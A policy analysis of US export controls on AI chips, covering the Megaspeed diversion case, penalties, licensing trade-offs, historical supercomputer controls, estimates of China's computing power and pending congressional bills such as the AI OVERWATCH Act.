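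The idea is now part of the annual defense bill, the House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip measures for the bill on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The text, released on December 8, includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and the House could vote within days, according to Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026). A former White House official told them the bill would also ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and order the Commerce Department to require licenses for remote access.

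The measures are not yet law, but they have a good chance of becoming law because Congress passes a defense bill nearly every year. Exporters should wait for the final text before choosing a tracking system.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, became a large buyer of Nvidia chips within a few years. Republican senator Cotton (2025) described it as a spin-off of a Chinese state-owned company and wrote that billions of dollars of American chips had gone to it. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, though that figure may include orders that Nvidia never delivered.

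The Department of Justice (2026) published the official timeline in a joint statement with the Commerce Department. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The same month, BIS agents and Singaporean police visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

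In an indictment made public on December 8, 2026, prosecutors accuse three men of diverting Nvidia servers to China for Megaspeed and its customers, among others. Some of those customers had ties to the Chinese military, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Megaspeed is not one of the three defendants. In November, *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026) reported that the company had denied any wrongdoing and hired outside lawyers to investigate. No court has ruled on the allegations.

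Even so, the case looks like a failure of customer checks. Megaspeed was a young company with a Chinese corporate background and enormous orders, and so showed several of the warning signs in BIS's guidance. BIS published that guidance in May 2025, after Megaspeed had bought its chips, but the advice to find out who owns a customer was much older. Nvidia stopped selling only after investigators asked for its records. It may have had its own doubts by then, but the timing suggests that the government's questions prompted the decision.

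Megaspeed's ownership could matter as much as the location of its chips. If its ultimate parent was in China, the headquarters rule required a license to sell it H200s, wherever it installed them. If it had truly separated from its Chinese parent, it could lawfully have bought chips for Malaysia at the time and rented them to Chinese customers, because the remote access rule did not yet exist. A spun-off company may still have a Chinese parent, so a seller has to trace its shareholders instead of relying on the company's description of itself.

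A server maker that checked only the government's lists would not have caught the problem. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026) reports that the company was not on the Commerce Department's list on November 10, 2026, about 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to it. Investigators sometimes have reason to keep a suspect off a list to avoid revealing what they know, but Megaspeed had known since the visit in June 2025 that it was under investigation.

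### What Congress is asking

Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) summarizes reporting on how the government handled the investigation, much of it based on unnamed officials. They say Nvidia's general counsel contacted the BIS investigators in August 2025 and claimed to have permission from Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. The staff declined to meet, and Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". Commerce later paused its work, reportedly at the Justice Department's request. Singapore's government says it asked for American help in September 2025 and got little.

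House Democrats wrote to the Commerce Secretary on November 19 to ask what influence Nvidia had over the US investigation of Megaspeed, and requested documents by December 1, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026). The Justice Department has not accused Nvidia or Commerce officials of wrongdoing. Republican committee chairs are asking about national security instead, partly because US officials accuse a former Megaspeed executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, told Congress in early December that he had shared no sensitive information. Shepardson and Freifeld report that he was due to testify again, in private, on December 10.

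A supplier may have good reason to contact investigators about a customer, since it often has evidence they need. It should do so through its lawyers and keep a record, because the contact can look like an attempt to interfere.

### A prosecution that reached inside the seller

The December indictment extends a case that prosecutors brought in March 2026. Viviani (2026), in *Chinese missile parts supplier, Megaspeed linked in $2.5B Nvidia server smuggling case*, values the case at $2.5 billion, which would be more than 8,000 eight-chip servers at roughly $300,000 each. The three defendants include a co-founder of a major American server manufacturer and one of its sales managers. The co-founder is awaiting trial, and the other two men are fugitives.

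If the charges are true, they show a weakness in BIS's reliance on sellers to check their customers. Even an excellent questionnaire can fail if the people who want the sale also review the answers. The remedy is to give compliance staff the power to stop an order and a way to report a senior executive to the board.

The case also shows that license review can't detect a sale to China for which nobody applied. Officials have to find such a sale afterward from shipping records, suppliers' data, informants or intelligence. The Justice Department says investigators worked on this case for more than a year.

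By mid-November 2026, the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six chip smuggling investigations. These cases are evidence of effort, but they don't measure the share of smuggling that officials catch, because more cases could mean better detection or more smuggling.

### Fines, prison and voluntary disclosure

Under the Export Control Reform Act, a person who willfully violates the rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. BIS can also impose civil penalties without proving intent. The maximum civil penalty for each violation is $300,000 (adjusted for inflation to $374,474 by 2025) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For chips, twice the transaction value is nearly always greater. An unlicensed sale of the Johor company's 512 H200s, worth about $12.8 million, could bring a civil penalty of up to about $25.6 million.

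A company that discovers its own violation can reduce the penalty by reporting it. BIS's penalty guidelines, as amended in 2024, start from different amounts depending on whether the company came forward and whether the violation was "egregious", which covers the most serious cases. For the same 512 chips:

| Type of case | Company disclosed it | Company did not |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | Up to $6.4 million | Up to $12.8 million |
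| Egregious | Up to $12.8 million | Up to $25.6 million |

BIS then adjusts the starting amount based on factors such as the company's cooperation, the quality of its compliance program and the harm to national security. Deliberately not disclosing a significant violation counts against the company.

The company has to report before the government learns the same facts from someone else. If a supplier waits until investigators ask for its records, as they did with Nvidia, it has probably lost the benefit of disclosing the sales they already know about. A company can send a short first notice while it investigates, and generally has 180 days to provide the full account. If the violation may have been willful, the company should also consider going to the Justice Department, since disclosing only to BIS doesn't protect it from prosecution.

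Disclosure also has a practical drawback. Once the supplier knows that the chips left illegally, it needs permission from BIS to repair them or even to help bring them back.

According to the joint statement, Commerce's penalties in export cases have risen eighteen-fold since the Biden administration. It gives no dollar amounts, and a few very large settlements can make up most of such a total. On November 20, President Trump promised "tremendous penalties" for companies that put data centers in other countries, but EconoTimes notes that he gave no details. The statutory limits apply unless Congress changes the law.

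### Losing export privileges

For a chip company, a denial order can be worse than a fine. BIS can use one to bar a company from any transaction involving items subject to the EAR, and everyone else must then stop supplying it with those items. After a criminal conviction, the ban can last up to ten years. If BIS thinks a violation is imminent, it can also issue a temporary order without a hearing, for up to 180 days at a time.

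A server maker under such an order could not switch to an Asian supplier, because American rules also cover advanced chips made in Taiwan. A cloud company could keep its existing machines, but nobody could lawfully service the covered chips it had bought or sell it new ones.

In April 2018, BIS imposed a denial order on ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment. Within a month, the company said it had stopped its main operations. BIS lifted the order that July, after ZTE paid $1 billion and put another $400 million in escrow.

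The Entity List is usually less drastic, because others can still apply for a license to supply a listed company. But BIS can use it without proving a violation. BIS warned in May 2025 guidance that it may list a foreign company for training AI models that could support Chinese weapons programs or military intelligence, even if the company broke no US rule. So a data center operator abroad can't rely entirely on a legal opinion that its Chinese business is permitted.

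## How well licensing balances security and commercial access

Any licensing rule will block some harmless sales and allow some harmful ones. A stricter rule usually allows fewer harmful sales but blocks more harmless ones. Simple arithmetic shows why two people who agree on the facts of a sale can still disagree about whether BIS should license it.

Let B be the benefit lost when BIS blocks a harmless sale, H the harm done when a bad sale goes ahead, and p the probability that a particular sale is bad. On average, approving the sale costs p × H, and refusing it costs (1 − p) × B. The two are equal when:

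p = B ÷ (B + H)

If the risk is higher than that, BIS should refuse the license. The 64 servers for the cloud company in Johor contain about $12.8 million of H200s. NVIDIA's gross margin is about 75%, so it might gain $9.6 million from the sale. If diversion of those chips would do $100 million of harm, BIS should refuse when the risk is above about 9%. If the harm would be $1 billion, it should refuse when the risk is above about 1%. Nobody has a good estimate of this harm, H, and much of the argument over chip exports is about how large it is.

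B is also uncertain. When chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell the same 512 chips to someone else, so a refusal costs Nvidia very little and the Johor company bears nearly all of the loss. American officials answer to American voters, so they have little reason to count that loss.

### Eight ways to draw the line

Regulators have used or proposed eight main devices for AI chips, usually in combination:

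| Device | Harmless trade it can block | Harmful trade it can permit | Who mainly pays for overblocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance threshold | Ordinary products that have become fast | Chips designed to fall just below the limit | Makers and buyers of mass-market products |
| Country list | Honest buyers in listed countries | Diversion through countries not yet listed | Companies in the listed countries |
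| Headquarters test | Subsidiaries doing harmless work | Sales to companies that hide their owners | Those subsidiaries, and sellers that must trace ownership |
| Quota | Any order that arrives after the quota is full | Bad orders that arrive earlier | Late and small buyers |
| Small-order exemption | Harmless orders just above the limit | Many small orders that add up | Mid-sized buyers |
| Trusted-buyer list | Sales to new and small companies | Misuse by a company already on the list | Small cloud companies |
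| Priority for domestic customers | Foreign orders when chips are scarce | Bad sales once Americans have enough | Foreign buyers, including allies |
| Case-by-case discretion | Sales that officials delay or misjudge | Sales that officials approve under pressure | Firms that can't afford to wait |

The basic reason for export controls is that a harmful sale hurts the public rather than anyone in the deal.

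A performance threshold is the easiest rule to apply because a seller can usually check a chip against it from the datasheet. But designers can aim just below it, as Nvidia did with the H20. Lowering the threshold could strengthen foreign rivals. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024) argued that these rivals have little commercial reason to pursue the most advanced chips while controls cover only a narrow class of them. If controls also cover slower chips, Chinese makers gain a much larger protected market, and the revenue can fund work on faster ones. The controls already cover at least one consumer product, Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card for video games, which has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 5,285, above the 4,800 threshold.

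Country lists are simple, but they treat every buyer in a country alike. In its comments on the AI Diffusion Rule, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) objected that BIS had ignored its own established country groups and left more than 20 NATO allies out of the favored tier. The correct number seems to be 19, but the objection was reasonable, since those left out included Poland and the Czech Republic.

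The headquarters test applies to a buyer wherever it operates. In 2024 the association asked BIS whether "headquartered" meant something objective, such as the place of incorporation, or a broader judgment about where a company belongs. An objective test is easier for sellers to apply, but buyers can evade it because a company can incorporate in Singapore in a few days. The broader test catches more front companies but leaves sellers less sure which buyers it covers.

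The advantage of quotas over the other measures is that they limit the total damage even if every check on individual buyers fails, as the 50% cap on sales to China does. But the country quotas in the AI Diffusion Rule were crude. India and Luxembourg would have had the same allowance, equal to 49,898 H200s over three years, or one chip for every 29,000 Indians and one for every 14 Luxembourgers. The association also predicted that companies would apply early and request more than they needed, partly to shut out competitors, and that a single large cloud company could use up a country's quota.

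An exemption for small orders spares officials many trivial cases, but it goes out of date quickly if BIS defines "small" by computing speed. The association reported that some members' products had become nearly four times as fast in two years. At that rate, the exemption that once covered 1,699 H200s would have covered only about 425 newer chips two years later. Trusted-buyer lists could reduce competition. The association said that universal status under the AI Diffusion Rule seemed designed to create a "global oligopoly" of large cloud companies. Such lists also concentrate risk, because a single approved company may control 100,000 chips.

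Discretion lets officials use evidence that no rule could anticipate, such as an intelligence report about a particular buyer. But firms can't predict the result, and one company may get a license for a product while its competitor waits. In 2024 the association proposed that BIS speed up licenses for comparable products once it had approved one, and publish a register of the product types it had licensed. Both ideas seem sensible for chips. BIS already published its limits in the January 2026 rule, so a register might tell Chinese buyers little new about them.

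### The computer controls of the 1980s and 1990s

The United States faced these choices during the Cold War, when it restricted exports of powerful computers, which could help to design nuclear weapons and break codes. In the 1980s the United States and Japan made nearly all the world's supercomputers, and they agreed on common safeguards for selling them. If officials were worried about a buyer's country, the buyer might have to keep the machine in a guarded building, log its use, shut out nationals of certain countries and let the supplier inspect the records.

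These safeguard plans were practical because the machines were few, cost millions of dollars each and needed constant attention from the manufacturer. A modern AI data center is similar in some ways, so comparable plans make sense for a site with 10,000 chips, but much less sense for a two-server order.

India's experience shows how refusing an export can encourage a competitor. India wanted a Cray supercomputer in the 1980s, but the US government would sell it only a slower model, for forecasting the monsoon. In 1988 the Indian government founded a center to develop its own supercomputers, and the center completed the PARAM 8000 in 1991. Critics of export controls like to cite this case, but the PARAM ran on British processors that India could buy abroad, while export controls today also restrict Chinese companies' access to the best processors.

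As computers spread, regulators came to rely on speed thresholds, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). They had to keep raising them:

| Approximate date | Threshold (MTOPS) | What it determined |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | What counted as a supercomputer |
| 1994 | 1,500 | What counted as a supercomputer |
| 1996 | 2,000 military, 7,000 civilian | When buyers in China, Russia, India and similar countries needed a license |
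| 1999 | 6,500 military, 12,300 civilian | The same |
| 2002 | 190,000 | The same, for both kinds of buyer |

The first and last figures had different legal effects, but the last is nearly a thousand times the first, equivalent to doubling about every 13 months. Between revisions, the controls came to cover ordinary computers. In 1999, for example, Apple's new Power Mac G4 desktop was fast enough to come under the restrictions.

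The same system also let through sales that it should have stopped. In 1996 the American company Silicon Graphics sold computers without a license to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. Congress responded by requiring exporters to notify the government before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to about 50 countries. The law also made the president wait 180 days after telling Congress before raising that threshold. Computers were doubling in speed about every year, so with a six-month wait the threshold was almost certain to be out of date.

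In 1995 Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart of Stanford University published *Building on the Basics*, the study that most shaped the relaxed rules. They argued that a threshold can work only if the important uses need more speed than a determined buyer could get from uncontrolled machines. The General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office) later criticized the administration for raising the limits without properly assessing the security risk. In December 2000 it concluded that controlling individual machines was ineffective because buyers could link many slower computers together.

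AI chips pass only part of this test. Their speed is growing about as fast as computers' did. Total processing performance (TPP) rose six- to ninefold from the H100 in 2022 to the Rubin chip in 2026, while the main TPP threshold has stayed at 4,800 since 2023. Linking machines is also routine, but BIS has at least partly dealt with that by measuring performance density and adding up the chips a data center supplies.

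The present controls have two advantages over the computer export controls of the 1990s. Dozens of companies sold fast personal computers then, whereas only a handful of firms design the best AI chips and a few factories make them. Weapons designers in the 1990s also needed a roughly fixed amount of computing power, so any machine above that level was enough, but the leading AI developers keep using more. Chips good enough for the best model of 2023 are not good enough for the best model of 2026, so controls can preserve an American lead even if Chinese companies eventually get every chip that is now restricted.

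*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) is more pessimistic. It notes that export controls have had limited long-run success in stopping the spread of technology, and suggests the present gap is unlikely to last. This is a fair reading of the history, but a control that delays a rival by only a few years may still be worthwhile if those years matter.

### How much computing power China has

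Researchers estimate China's computing power in H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of the H100, so an H200 counts as one H100 even though its memory is faster.

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025. The median is 660,000, or about a third of China's total computing power. Epoch AI found evidence of nearly 300,000 in indictments and investigative reporting, then allowed for undetected smuggling. The 300,000 is about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself, which implies roughly 1.2 million from those two sources. Smuggled chips would then be about a fifth of China's total at the low end of the range and more than half at the high end.

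Trade records offer a partial check on the median estimate. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At $300,000 per eight-chip server, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 85,000 chips, or 13% of the median estimate. Customs records can disagree for innocent reasons, for example if one country records where goods were made and the other records where they went next. Still, a gap this large is consistent with the smuggling cases that prosecutors have brought.

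ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reaches a higher total, about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, by adding lawful shipments, smuggled chips, domestic production and an estimate of Western cloud access. In a companion article, another ChinaTalk writer estimated how much computing China's AI companies need and got 2.8 million. The two writers did not compare figures until they had finished, which is good practice, but the second writer admits to a lot of guesswork and says both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to match.

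Rented computing power is the least certain part of China's computing supply. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be using between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents this way. The upper figure is more than three times ChinaTalk's estimate for everything China has, so it is better understood as a ceiling on what might be available. Cloud companies don't publish the real number. The November 2026 rule should give BIS some of the missing data, since operators above the threshold now need licenses.

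China is far behind the United States in AI computing power by any of the central estimates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* calculates that at the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips, excluding smuggled chips. Each of the top American cloud companies alone owned more, and China's share had been falling. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia had 7% of the capacity of the largest American site.

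BIS approved roughly 880,000 chips for Chinese companies in six months. Measured in H100-equivalents, that is more than the median estimate for all smuggling through 2025. Beijing let in only a fraction of the approved chips, but the comparison suggests that a permissive license policy could add more to China's computing power than smuggling has.

### What Chinese developers say

Chinese developers generally confirm that they are short of chips. In a 2024 interview, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng said the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. Lin Junyang, then one of Alibaba's AI leaders, said in early 2026 that American computing power might be "one to two orders of magnitude larger than ours," according to FDD Action's *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026). FDD Action is an advocacy group that supports tighter controls.

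Remote access seems to matter a lot to some Chinese AI developers. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, published by The Business Times in November 2026, reports that Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. The article relies on unnamed sources, and Moonshot has a reason to complain because it would like the rule changed. But the claim is fairly credible, since a start-up that depends on investors gains little from saying its products will be late.

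It is unclear how much the controls have slowed Chinese AI, because nobody can observe how much computing power Chinese companies would have bought without them. DeepSeek and others have also built strong models with less computing power, and the shortage may have caused some of that efficiency.

### What the controls have cost American companies

Nvidia's sales to China, including Hong Kong, rose from $5.8 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023 to $17.1 billion two years later, despite two rounds of chip controls. China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 21% to 13% over the same period because sales elsewhere grew faster. The H20 letter and Beijing's own restrictions then nearly closed the Chinese market to Nvidia. In the quarter to July 2026, H200 sales to China were less than 1% of data center revenue of $89 billion, according to 凤凰网's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026).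 In the next quarter, H200 sales to China were $2.4 billion out of $107.6 billion, or 2.2%.

AMD told investors in 2025 that the restrictions on its MI308 chip, which it had designed for China, would reduce its revenue that year by about $1.5 billion. The expected loss was modest, equal to nearly 6% of its 2024 revenue.

The industry's main commercial argument is that sales abroad pay for research at home. In 2024 the Semiconductor Industry Association said that overseas customers accounted for more than 80% of American chip sales, and China alone for 35% in 2022. It cited a 2020 report by the Boston Consulting Group, which projected that American companies would lose 18 percentage points of world market share and 37% of their revenue under a complete ban on chip sales to China. The projection assumed that other suppliers would fill the gap, but the actual controls cover only a small class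 of products that Chinese makers can't yet supply in quantity.

The argument about research is hard to accept for Nvidia at present. Its revenue doubled in a year while China contributed almost nothing. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, it spent $9.2 billion on operating expenses, including research, and returned $28.1 billion to shareholders. It could easily have spent another $2.4 billion on research. The loss would hurt a smaller chip company more, or Nvidia itself in a slump.

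The best study of suppliers' losses covers a wider set of controls than those on AI chips. In a 2024 staff report for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Matteo Crosignani, Lina Han, Marco Macchiavelli and André Silva compared American companies whose Chinese customers had come under export controls with similar companies. The affected suppliers dropped Chinese customers, including some that the controls did not target, and the researchers found no sign that they found new customers elsewhere to replace them. The suppliers' share prices fell by about 2.5% relative to the market, a total loss of some $130 billion. Their profits and employment also fell, as did lending to them.

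The study is good evidence that controls also affect harmless trade. It is weaker evidence about AI chips, because it includes many industries and mostly covers years when Nvidia was not turning customers away. Share prices also reflect investors' expectations, which can be wrong.

### Chinese chipmakers and other foreign reactions

Chinese chipmakers have grown quickly from a small base. Cambricon's revenue rose more than fortyfold in the first half of 2025, to about $400 million. In 2023, before the latest controls, Chinese equipment makers were already winning nearly half of the machinery tenders from Chinese chip factories, according to figures quoted by the Semiconductor Industry Association. The association blames American controls for hastening this. But Beijing wanted self-sufficiency long before the chip controls began, and its limits on H200 imports suggest it would protect its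 chipmakers whatever Washington did.

Chinese chipmakers' main problem is producing enough chips. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, the H200 is only slightly more powerful than Huawei's Ascend 910C, but Huawei's production capacity was 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 and may fall to 2.2% in 2027. The paper also finds that Chinese memory makers are catching up rapidly, which could ease one of the shortages limiting production.

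There is less evidence about buyers in other countries. The association says foreign customers are choosing non-American parts even when no rule requires it, to avoid future delays, but its 2024 comments don't name or count them. The claim is plausible for ordinary components, since a factory can often find another supplier. It is harder to believe for the best AI chips, because Nvidia can sell nearly everything it makes. If supply catches up with demand, buyers in places like Malaysia will have more choice, and a six-month wait for an American license will put American suppliers at a disadvantage.

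### The argument for tighter licensing

People who want fewer sales to China point to its shortage of AI chips. Chris McGuire, a former US official cited by FDD Action, estimates that the best American AI chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and will be 17 times as powerful in 2027. McGuire calculates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. If a lack of computing power is holding Chinese developers back, the United States would remove that constraint on its main rival in return for a small share of one company's revenue, and it couldn't get the chips back if relations worsened.

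The best argument against refusing more licenses is that licensing only affects companies that apply, and smugglers and Chinese chipmakers don't. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls rely on officials being able to check who uses a chip after its sale and detect diversion through other countries, but give them no means of doing so. Refusing more licenses may therefore push some buyers toward smugglers, and the government might do better to spend its effort on catching smugglers.

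Smuggling is a good reason for more enforcement, but it doesn't justify large lawful sales. With 880,000 chips approved, lawful sales can supply more chips than smuggling can. Smuggled chips are also expensive and risky for the buyer, and they come without the manufacturer's support.

### The argument for freer sales

The economic case for exporting more is strongest for countries other than China. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, by the trade lawyer Thomas Howell, argues that extra restrictions reduce American companies' revenue and encourage customers to design products without American technology. It quotes David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, who called excessive delays "a gift for Huawei" and feared that in five years developing countries might be using Huawei's computers and DeepSeek's models.

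Companies that build their software around Nvidia's chips tend to keep buying them. If US licensing delays their orders while Huawei offers quick delivery, the United States could lose these customers for a decade, along with any influence it has over how they use the technology.

However, Huawei has little ability to export chips in large numbers, because its capacity is a few percent of Nvidia's and Chinese customers want all it can make. The same fact undermines the case for selling to China itself. Howell's article, from the fall of 2025, also relied on a White House official's statement that there was no shortage of AI chips. Within weeks, Nvidia was telling investors that cloud companies were sold out. As long as that is true, each chip sold to China is one that a buyer in the US or Europe doesn't get, and freer exports add little to total sales.

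Supporters of freer sales have a stronger case when it comes to harmless buyers in Malaysia or Brazil, who gain nothing from the policy and now have to wait for BIS to decide. Faster decisions for these buyers would pose little security risk if BIS had enough staff to review their applications properly.

### The argument for simpler rules

In 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association asked for controls that were "simple and straightforward" for companies to follow and for BIS to enforce. Complex rules favor companies that can pay specialist lawyers, and they take up time at BIS, which has lost a fifth of its staff. They also fail as a security measure when honest sellers misread them.

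As an example of how rules can interact, the association said that under the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS would have counted the same silicon against a country's quota each time it crossed a border in the supply chain. A country with a large packaging industry could therefore have used up its quota without installing any AI servers.

However, much of the complexity has a purpose. BIS added performance density, the headquarters rule and the remote access rule to close particular gaps, and removing them would mostly help the buyers officials worry about.

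BIS could make the rules easier to apply without removing any of them. It could publish a tool that sellers can use to check whether a shipment needs a license. It could also set a timetable for revising its thresholds, as it has already done for the transistor limits through 2029. Experience with the 1990s controls suggests that a timetable would be valuable, since most of the problems then came from thresholds that stayed in place too long.

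### Priority for American buyers

Congress has tried to settle some of these questions by statute. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, sponsored the GAIN AI Act of 2025. According to Mondaq, the bill would have required chipmakers applying for an export license to certify that they had offered the chips to American buyers first and had no backlog of American orders.

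The Senate passed the measure in October 2025 as part of the annual defense bill, but the House version did not include it. By December, negotiators were expected to leave it out, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips* (2025). Nvidia had lobbied against it.

In *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), Banks says the main ideas went into the January 2026 rule for China. That is partly true. The rule requires the seller to certify that exports won't delay American orders, but it gives American buyers no right to claim the chips. A right of first refusal would be easier for outsiders to check, because the buyer would know whether it received an offer, but it would be slower, because the seller would have to make the offer and wait for replies before each export.

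Howell describes this kind of priority as protectionism, which is partly right. Letting an American shopping website buy a chip ahead of a hospital in Jakarta does nothing for security. Putting the website ahead of a Chinese AI developer does improve security, but refusing the export to the developer would do so more directly.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

On April 30, 2026, Banks and Warren introduced a successor in the Senate, the AI OVERWATCH Act, which covers approval of sales as well as priority. According to Banks's office, the Senate text would require the Commerce Department to certify that a sale of less advanced AI chips would not reduce American supply, use up foundry capacity or give unauthorized users remote access. Exports to countries of concern would need licenses rather than blanket approvals, and the most advanced chips would be off limits for 18 months.

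The House version, by Brian Mast, gives Congress a more direct role. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* explains that the administration would have to notify Congress before approving a sale, and Congress would have 30 days to block it by joint resolution. FDD Action (2026) compares this to the process for arms sales since 1976. Mast's original bill would also have canceled existing licenses and stopped new ones until the administration submitted a national security strategy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports*.

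Judging by arms sales, Congress would rarely manage to block a chip export with its veto. A president can veto a joint resolution, so Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to stop a sale that the White House wants. It has apparently never blocked an arms sale this way, although it has delayed some and obtained changes to others. For chips, the main effects would probably be publicity and a wait of up to 30 days on top of a process that many exporters already find too slow. The publicity could be useful, since Mast had to use his committee's powers to reveal the approvals for China months after BIS had granted them.

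The Senate's defense bill included the act from July 2026. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that the two companies were lobbying the administration in September to remove or soften the chip provisions. They seem to have had less success than in 2025. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose agreement was needed, accepted a package that keeps both the 30-day window and the 18-month ban. The package also includes the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking machines.

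The House's defense bill contains all three acts, and Congress was on track to pass it within days, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). The bill was not law as of December 9. Companies with unused H200 licenses would lose them if the final text keeps Mast's provision canceling those licenses.

If the bill passes in December, the ban on Blackwell-class chips will run until about the middle of 2028. Nvidia has already replaced Blackwell with Rubin, so by then Blackwell chips will be well behind the best available. Congress will then have to decide again whether they are worth restricting. In the 1990s, by contrast, the 2,000 MTOPS limit stayed in the law until a president went through the procedure for raising it.
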